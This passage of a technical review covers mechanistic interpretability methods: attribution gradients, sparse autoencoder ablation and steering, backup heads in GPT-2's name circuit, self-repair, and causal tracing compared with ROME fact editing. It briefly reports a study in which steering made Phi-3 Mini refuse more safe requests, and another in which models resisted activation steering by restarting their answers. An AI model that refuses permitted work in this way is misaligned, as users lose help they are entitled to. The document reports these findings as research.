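F′(H) = F(H) + ζ · (H − h)

For a natural input, H − h lies in V, so the added term is zero and F′ equals F. But if an intervention changes the activations by u on average, its average effect under F′ differs from its average effect under F by u · ζ. If u lies partly outside V, we can choose ζ to make the average effect under F′ any size, positive or negative.

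How much this matters depends on how much of the activation space natural inputs cover. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the differences within a group span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. Larger collections of text cover far more of the space, and Guo and colleagues caution that a narrow range in a sample does not imply a narrow range overall. The theorem shows that observation isn't guaranteed to be reliable, but experiments are needed to find out whether it misleads in practice.

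A researcher who has the model's weights can also calculate the gradient ∇F(H), which gives the output's response to a small change in any direction, including those no input has explored. One backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients during training, produces it for a prompt. If an intervention changes the activations by Δ(H), its predicted effect is the average over prompts of

Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

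This quantity is the intervention's attribution. Guo and colleagues tested it on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared the attribution with a linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation at the last token.

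When single features were ablated, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where there was a change, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong, and it predicted no change for the many features that were active only at earlier tokens, which it never reads. But the probe also failed when it did predict a change. For small pushes along a feature's direction, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the probe's coefficient was typically more than twenty times the attribution.

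Duplicated information can let a coordinate predict the output without affecting it. If two coordinates always have equal values and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first does nothing. Curvature can also make predictions differ from effects, because a straight line fitted across many prompts can have a different slope from the model's response at each prompt.

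Ranking features by an observational method can miss those with larger effects. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

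The gradient is a better guide to small changes in a feature's activation than to large clamps. For pushes equal to a feature's highest observed activation, it still gave the right direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that level, which is within the range of the clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet, its prediction was off by more than half for most features.

### Deleting features for single words

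Labels are easiest to check when a feature responds to one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features among 3.9 million from six models and three families of SAE. For their ablations, they selected features whose decoder direction was unusually close to a single word's embedding, the vector the model starts from when it reads that word. They then removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's *logit*, the score the model turns into a probability. As controls, they removed other features from the same SAE that had similar average activations.

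Removing a single-word feature lowered its word's logit by more than the controls did in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, but the typical effect was small. Over half of the features stood for ordinary nouns, and removing one of these lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds against a word whose logit is unchanged by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%. "Necessary" here means that removing the feature has a reliable effect, not that the model can no longer produce the word.

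The measurement is also narrow. A feature for "dog" is active when the model has just read "dog", but the test records only how strongly the model then predicts "dog" as the next word. A feature that helps the model infer what the dog is doing could score close to zero.

Results by layer fit that concern. In Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs from the GemmaScope family, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. But across the Gemma models, removing early features disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times more than removing late features did. Early features seem to matter mainly through the computation that follows them, so a test that measures only the output can miss their role.

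The result also depended on the choice of SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, removal had a significant effect at 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope features, but at 18 of 25 with BatchTopK features. Because the model was the same, the claim that it depends on its feature for a word is partly a claim about the SAE. Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with the LlamaScope family, where a word's rank in a readout at the same layer stayed close to its original value 96–98% of the time. They conclude that other features carry the same information. But they tested no other SAE family on the two models they used with LlamaScope, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, so the difference may come from the models.

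### Equal strength and random directions

A larger effect may only mean a larger push. Researchers who compare two interventions therefore have to make them equally strong, and they can define strength in more than one way. They can match the length of the change to the activations. Or they can match the change in the model's predictions, usually with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and q the altered one, this is

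KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the method of matching interventions for strength can change how they compare. They patched a fixed group of features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They did this both with activations from the SAE's encoder and with activations refitted by another method. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder patches caused 175 switches. When the refitted patches were scaled to equal length, they failed to cause 11 of those switches and caused one new one. When they were scaled to equal KL divergence, they gave the same result as the encoder patches on every input.

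KL had an advantage here because the researchers set each scale using the model's predictions on the input being tested, including its predictions for the two answers. When they left those answers out of the calculation, two switches disappeared. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching lengths separately at each token gave closer agreement than KL or any other method. A comparison that reports "equal strength" is therefore incomplete unless it also says how strength was matched.

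Length is a weak control because models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a small push of length c along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F records how sharply the predictions respond in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for a labelled feature as for a random direction, pushes of equal length give the feature four times the KL. Matching them requires halving the feature's push.

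*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering direction in Qwen3-14B with random directions matched for KL divergence. The steering direction was the average difference between paired examples and was meant to make the model prefer the truth to agreeing with the user. It moved the paper's score by 4.23. The random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none of the 320 had as large an effect as the real one. Without these controls, a reader would credit the whole effect to the concept, although random directions accounted for about a quarter of it.

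Outperforming random directions is still an easy test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so the test never includes similar directions. Luo and colleagues also built directions from the same paired examples after randomly swapping the two members of some pairs. Four of these 320 directions had larger effects than the original, and all four pointed largely the same way. Across all the controls, directions with a cosine similarity to the original of only about 0.3 achieved 73% of its effect. The experiment covers one behaviour at one layer. Reversing the direction reversed the effect, which supports the claim that the direction matters, but a great many other directions would have worked nearly as well.

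### Off-target effects

Even a clamp that passes these controls may do more than its feature's label suggests. An *off-target effect* is a change in a behaviour the experimenter didn't mean to alter. Anthropic made an early attempt to look for such effects systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), testing 29 features related to social bias a few months after Golden Gate Claude. Steering sometimes had off-target effects. More encouragingly, steering a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of social bias without making the text worse.

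*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found clearer side effects in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Clamping features to make the model refuse harmful requests also made it refuse more safe ones and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model refused none of the test questions, so extra refusals do not explain the lower scores. The clamp had impaired something that a label about refusal does not mention and that could not have been detected by measuring only how often the model refused.

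Results in medicine are also mixed. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) concluded that SAEs may help detect when a model relies improperly on a patient's demographics, but that steering SAE features did little to reduce bias in realistic tasks.

### Bad features or badly chosen ones

Defenders of SAEs reply that poor steering doesn't show that the features are unreal, since the cause may be a poor choice of feature or a poor dictionary. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* makes the best-developed case that the choice of feature matters. It gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words its direction promotes, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt boosts those promoted words. Few features score highly on both.

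One feature in the study is active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect makes sense, but anyone who expected the model to write "primary" would have recorded a failure.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, around three times the benchmark's own figures for SAEs. The filter explains only part of this increase. When the researchers reran the test without it, the scores were 0.293 and 0.387, already above the benchmark's figures, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions. The filter also removes failing features along with their concepts, instead of finding better features for those concepts. The improved scores therefore come from a more favourable set of concepts than the one used to test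 the rival methods.

*Steering LLMs?* attributes more of the problem to inaccurate labels. Its researchers matched features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate clamp value for each feature. On several forums, the clamped features did about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that features which match a concept are usually bad at producing it, and suggests that many of the original labels were inaccurate. But the researchers kept only the 50 best matches, so their result shows that good features exist but is weak evidence about a typical one.

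A concept may also be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and that adding related features can help. If a concept is spread this way, clamping a single feature would understate what the dictionary contains about it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a test of how well different methods make a model answer in a chosen language. A difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the test does not show whether the SAE dictionary caused the large gap.

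The reply explains some of the poor results, especially those that rest on careless labels. But if every failed clamp can be blamed on choosing the wrong feature, the claim is untestable. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the rule for selecting features on one set of prompts and measuring effects on another. Guo and colleagues did this with groups of up to ten features. For every model and task, groups chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation. But the experiment didn't use the features' labels, so a feature that reliably changes an answer may still be mislabeled.

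## The indirect-object circuit and the heads that take over

The size of the change an ablation makes to a model's output shows how important the removed part was only if the rest of the network carries on as before. In a 2022 study of the language model GPT-2 small, researchers removed the three parts that write the answer in a simple grammatical task, but other parts took over, so the model still answered correctly.

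*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), tested a model on finishing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). To score the model, they subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences with varied names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

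### How GPT-2 small finds the name

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. At each token position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones. It collects information from them in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head puts most of its weight on "Mary" at the last position, it brings information about "Mary" to the position where the model predicts the next word. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

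Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the replacement value reaches only a chosen later part of the network. The replacements came from sentences with three unrelated names and no single right answer, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and a separate test showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them *name movers*.

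The name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John" because four earlier heads, which attend to the second "John", steer them away from that name. The output of these four heads carries two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. To separate the signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences that differed in only one of them. Changing the name signal to a random name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal comes from still earlier heads that detect repeated words.

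The complete explanation is a *circuit* of 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, the remaining heads still produced 87% of the logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it favor the wrong name more often. An extra sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%, while one about John lowered it to 0.4%. This test didn't intervene on activations, so it is evidence about how the model handles ordinary text.

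### The answer survives without its writers

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had little influence before the ablation, now wrote the correct name, and the researchers called them *backup name movers*. Four of them behave much like the original three. The other four vary, and one normally copies the wrong name.

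Besides the backups, two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, contributed to the compensation. They normally lower the model's score for the right name, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. After the ablation, both lowered it less, and 10.7 even began to raise it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model depends on the backups. On their prompts, removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing each group alone would therefore have underestimated both.

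Even a circuit that includes the backup heads is incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently, which would mean that the circuit is missing components the model uses. Random sets produced only small gaps between the two, but a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

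### Restoring and corrupting

An ablation can miss a part that matters. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two parts, A and B, and both equal 1. Setting either one alone to 0, which is called noising, leaves the output at 1 because the other part still produces it. Now start from a corrupted run in which both are 0. Restoring A to 1, which is called denoising, brings the output back to 1, so we can see that A matters, which we couldn't see from noising.

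The result depends on the rule that combines A and B:

| Output | Both intact | A corrupted | Both corrupted | A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B (OR-like) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of A and B (AND-like) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is the only arrangement in which both tests detect A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that this pattern holds in general for circuits built from these three arrangements.

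Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR-like. The comparison helps, but in the toy case B is active all along, whereas a backup head is nearly inactive until the name movers fail. Suppose B is 0 while A works and becomes 1 only when A is removed. Corrupting B in the intact network has no effect because B was already 0. Restoring B from the intact run also has no effect because the restored value is 0, so both tests now miss B.

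Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on every measurement of that part in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. To tell the two apart, they ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main parts, and check whether the effect grows. It grows from 0 to 1 for the toy backup and stays at 0 for an irrelevant part.

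On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first.

### What to put in place of an activation

The common replacement values for an ablated head differ in what they take away.

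- *Zero ablation* gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the head's average output as a constant.
- *Mean ablation* keeps whatever the averaged prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.
- *Resampled ablation* uses the output from another prompt. The result depends on which prompt that is, so researchers average over several.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a fourth, *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions.

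Zero can be a surprisingly strong intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place replacement values on a scale set by two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The natural value a has a dose of 1, the midpoint has 0, and the value from the opposite prompt has −1. Suppose a neuron is at 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. Only the midpoint, 4, removes the distinction between them. Zero ablation and mean ablation can both be called "removing the neuron", but they give different doses. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, well beyond its value for the false statement. If its average over a dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal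 in place.

An average also depends on which prompts it is taken over. Every sentence in the name task contains a repeated name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that some name is repeated, which the model needs for the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the circuit's score fell when resampled values replaced the averages, and rose as more prompts were averaged. The 87% figure therefore depends on how the rest of the model was ablated as well as on the circuit itself.

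### The measure of success

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how such choices affect which heads an experiment finds. They corrupted the second "John" either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding random noise to its embedding. They then restored the heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

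When the researchers swapped the names and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers and both heads that write against the answer. When they used noise and measured the probability of the right name, they detected no name movers. The noise seems to have disturbed more than the information about the name. The name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but after noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four heads that normally guide the name movers recovered only about half of the logit difference after noise, but all of it after a name swap.

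The researchers also missed a head when they kept the name swap but measured probability instead of logits. This was head 11.10, one of the two that push the model away from the right name. A logit can fall without limit, but the original answer's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, most of what was possible, but the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027.

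Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names and measuring the logit difference, but even with that combination they missed two of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", they found all three with nearly every method, because the choice of which words to corrupt determines which information patching can trace.

### How much self-repair there is

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers of attention heads, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, later layers restored about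 70% of the lost logit.

Researchers measure self-repair as the difference between a part's *direct effect* and its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the part adds to the answer's logit through its own output, with everything else held at its original value. The total effect also includes how later parts respond. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up for the other 0.3.

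In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) applied this measure to single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, including the Pythia models and Llama-7B. Its size varied greatly from one token to the next, so no single percentage would correct an ablation result for it. Sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, and the right token became more likely after the ablation.

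Several mechanisms contribute. One is normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

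If the original logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Normalisation alone therefore offsets almost 40% of the loss. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The model is only rescaling what is left, so this mechanism is not a backup. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect because it may shorten the vector a lot.

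A second mechanism of self-repair is the loss of opposition from later parts of the model. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first part also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the experimenter records the difference of 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave like this, although the neurons differed between prompts.

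Head 10.7 in the name task is another example. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score. When the name movers are removed, the head has less to suppress. This effect explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that most self-repair is the loss of opposition. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, varied the dose λ on the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal has fallen far enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines,

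contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the later part contributes at the midpoint and γ is its response to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52. A negative slope means that the part already pushes against the signal in the untouched model. As the signal weakens, so does the push, and once the signal reverses, pushing against it favours the original answer. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention fit the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

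If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many supposed backups are not triggered by a failure. But they chose the 81 candidates for outputs that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not be typical. The lines also hold only for doses between −1 and 1.

Rushing and Nanda explain the backup heads differently. They suggest that many heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it removes the signal that would prompt the others. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. They also saw these heads moving names in other kinds of text. On this account, the backups are ordinary name movers that usually run after another head has already moved the name. The account fits less well with heads that do basic tasks, such as copying information from the previous token, since these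 do not seem to have replacements.

Correction also occurs when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. They suggest that this may be why clamping and steering often need large values, though they did not test the idea. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this kind of correction cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

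### Resistance to steering while a model writes

This compensation happens while a model computes a single token. A model that writes a long answer can also recover by reading what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them at every generated token towards an unrelated SAE feature. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

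In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, although the steering stayed on throughout. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of the 4,877. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a second attempt.

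To look for the cause, the researchers compared answers placed after the matching questions with answers placed after other questions, and identified 26 features whose activity differed. Clamping all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with several attempts by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Clamping randomly chosen features with similar activity did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still occurred when they were clamped to zero.

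Reading the irrelevant text is enough to prompt a restart, so the model need not detect the interference with its activations. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model as if it had written them. The copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, so steering makes a restart less likely. The copy's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 50% under steering.

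The model's recovery after the restart is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text it wrote after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the score was 30.4, and with no passage it was 8.7. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery. The comparison may overstate the other half, because they count an episode as resistance only if the later attempt improved. The post-correction texts may therefore have been selected for success, unlike the other continuations.

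### When ablation changes nothing

If an experimenter ablates a feature and the behaviour survives, the result shows that, on those prompts and by that measure, the model could do without the feature's natural value once later parts had responded to the replacement. For some purposes this is enough. For example, a developer who hoped to remove the behaviour by deleting the feature learns that this will not work.

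A feature whose ablation has little effect may still have been contributing beforehand. In the name task, the name movers account for much of the model's performance on ordinary sentences, yet removing them lowers it by 5%. The feature may also become necessary if something else fails, since a dormant backup has no effect until the main parts are gone.

Two further experiments can reveal hidden compensation. In the first, the experimenter holds later parts at their original values, which prevents them from responding and exposes the feature's direct effect. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply. In the second, the experimenter also ablates the suspected substitutes. If the experimenter doesn't know which parts to suspect, testing combinations soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form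 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and an SAE may have millions of features.

An ablation may also show no effect because it left the relevant information in place, or because the measure could not detect the loss. An experimenter can check for both problems by applying the same replacement and measure to a part already known to matter. If ablating that part also seems to have no effect, the replacement or the measure may be at fault.

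## Locating and editing facts in GPT models

If a language model kept each fact in one place, a developer could correct an error by changing the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues reported doing something close to this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They found a site in the network that could restore a model's answer to a factual prompt, then changed the answer by rewriting the weights at that kind of site. The successful edit seemed to confirm the fact's location, but later experiments showed that the same edit works nearly as well in layers where the locating method finds little sign of the fact.

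### Causal tracing

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The MLP computes a long list of neuron activations from the residual stream. A matrix called the *down-projection*, W, then turns this list into a vector that the MLP adds back to the stream.

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these parts supply the answer to a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising that runs the model three times.

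1. In the clean run, they record every activation and the probability p of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation in embeddings, so the model loses much of its information about the subject. The probability falls to p*.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put one clean activation back, at one layer and one token position. The rest of the network runs on from there, and the probability becomes p′.

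The noise lowers the answer's probability by p − p*, and restoring the activation raises it by p′ − p*. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where restoring a clean activation helps.

They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the last token of the subject was a new finding.

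At that site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then tested whether the effect of restoring a residual-stream vector depended on the MLPs. They restored the vector as before but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, so their earlier effect must have passed through the MLPs above them. Restoring higher layers still helped. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such contrast between lower and higher layers.

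"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes, based on its experiments, that MLPs in the middle layers read the subject's name at its last token and add properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that the middle layers are interchangeable, so that any one of them could store any fact.

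The experiment with the fixed MLPs is better evidence for storage than restoring the residual stream alone, which shows only that the vector contains enough information to recover the answer. Earlier layers may have put that information there. The noise is also a weakness, for the reasons discussed with the name task.

### Writing a fact into one layer

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which changes the down-projection matrix W of a single MLP. They treat W as a memory that receives a key k, which represents the subject, and returns a value Wk, which represents information about that subject. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model takes three steps.

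1. Find the key k* by averaging the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random openings.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. The search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

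Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary, and including it limits the edit's effect on other subjects. The edit is "rank one", meaning that for any input it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, Λ, so it resembles a push along a single direction.

After a ROME edit, the model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of 10,000 question records, about as often as after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. On CounterFact, a harder set of false statements that the researchers wrote to test editing, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about other subjects, while rival methods achieved only one or the other. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs are important for storing facts.

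### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

If an edit works because it replaces a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing locates that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. At each of nine layers, they measured how strongly tracing linked each fact to that layer and how well a ROME edit worked there.

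For tracing, they used the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovers:

tracing effect = (p′ − p*) / (p − p*)

In one of their examples, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so an activation that brought it back to 0.462 would score 0.5. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, which means that even a sharp peak identifies a band of layers and not a single one. For editing, they used the rise in the probability q of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

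rewrite score = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before)

ROME and a successor, MEMIT, edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts outside that range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to do slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each quantity could explain.

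| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Causal tracing therefore had little variation to predict, which makes the near-zero correlation weaker evidence against it than it looks. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the poorer result at the last layer. The high scores matter more than the correlation, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

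Hase and colleagues tried to recover the expected relationship by changing the editing task, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing predicted editing success best in a task that copied the tracing set-up, in which they added noise to the subject and edited the weights until the model gave the correct answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose a layer. The main result also held for other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and for other models and datasets.

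The result is partly consistent with the account of Meng and colleagues, who conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable. If so, an edit should work in any of them, whichever one holds the old fact. But the conjecture doesn't explain why edits also worked at layer 1 and layer 25. The conjecture also makes editing a weaker test, since an edit that would have worked in any of a dozen layers does not confirm a claim about one of them.

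### A patch that opens its own route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation that begins with patching. Instead of replacing a whole activation, a researcher can replace only the amount of it that lies along one direction v of length 1. If b is the activation on the base prompt and s the activation on the source prompt, the patched activation is

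b′ = b + (s · v − b · v) v

This is a clamp whose target comes from another prompt. If the model then gives the source prompt's answer, v may carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but the result alone doesn't prove it.

The patch works only if the two prompts differ along v, since otherwise the term in brackets is zero, and if changes along v affect the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that v can meet both conditions by combining two directions, one that varies between prompts but has no effect on the output and one that would affect the output but never varies.

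To show this, they built a small network that takes one number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs x₃ + 2x₂. The second entry, x₂, is always 0, so the output equals x and comes entirely from the third entry, x₃. The base input is −1, which gives the hidden vector (−1, 0, −1) and output −1. The source input is 1, which gives (1, 0, 1) and output 1.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's projection on v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1, 0), to the base:

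(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

The output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, which is the source's answer. Yet x₃, the coordinate that normally carries the signal, is still −1.

| Direction patched | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| x₂ only | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
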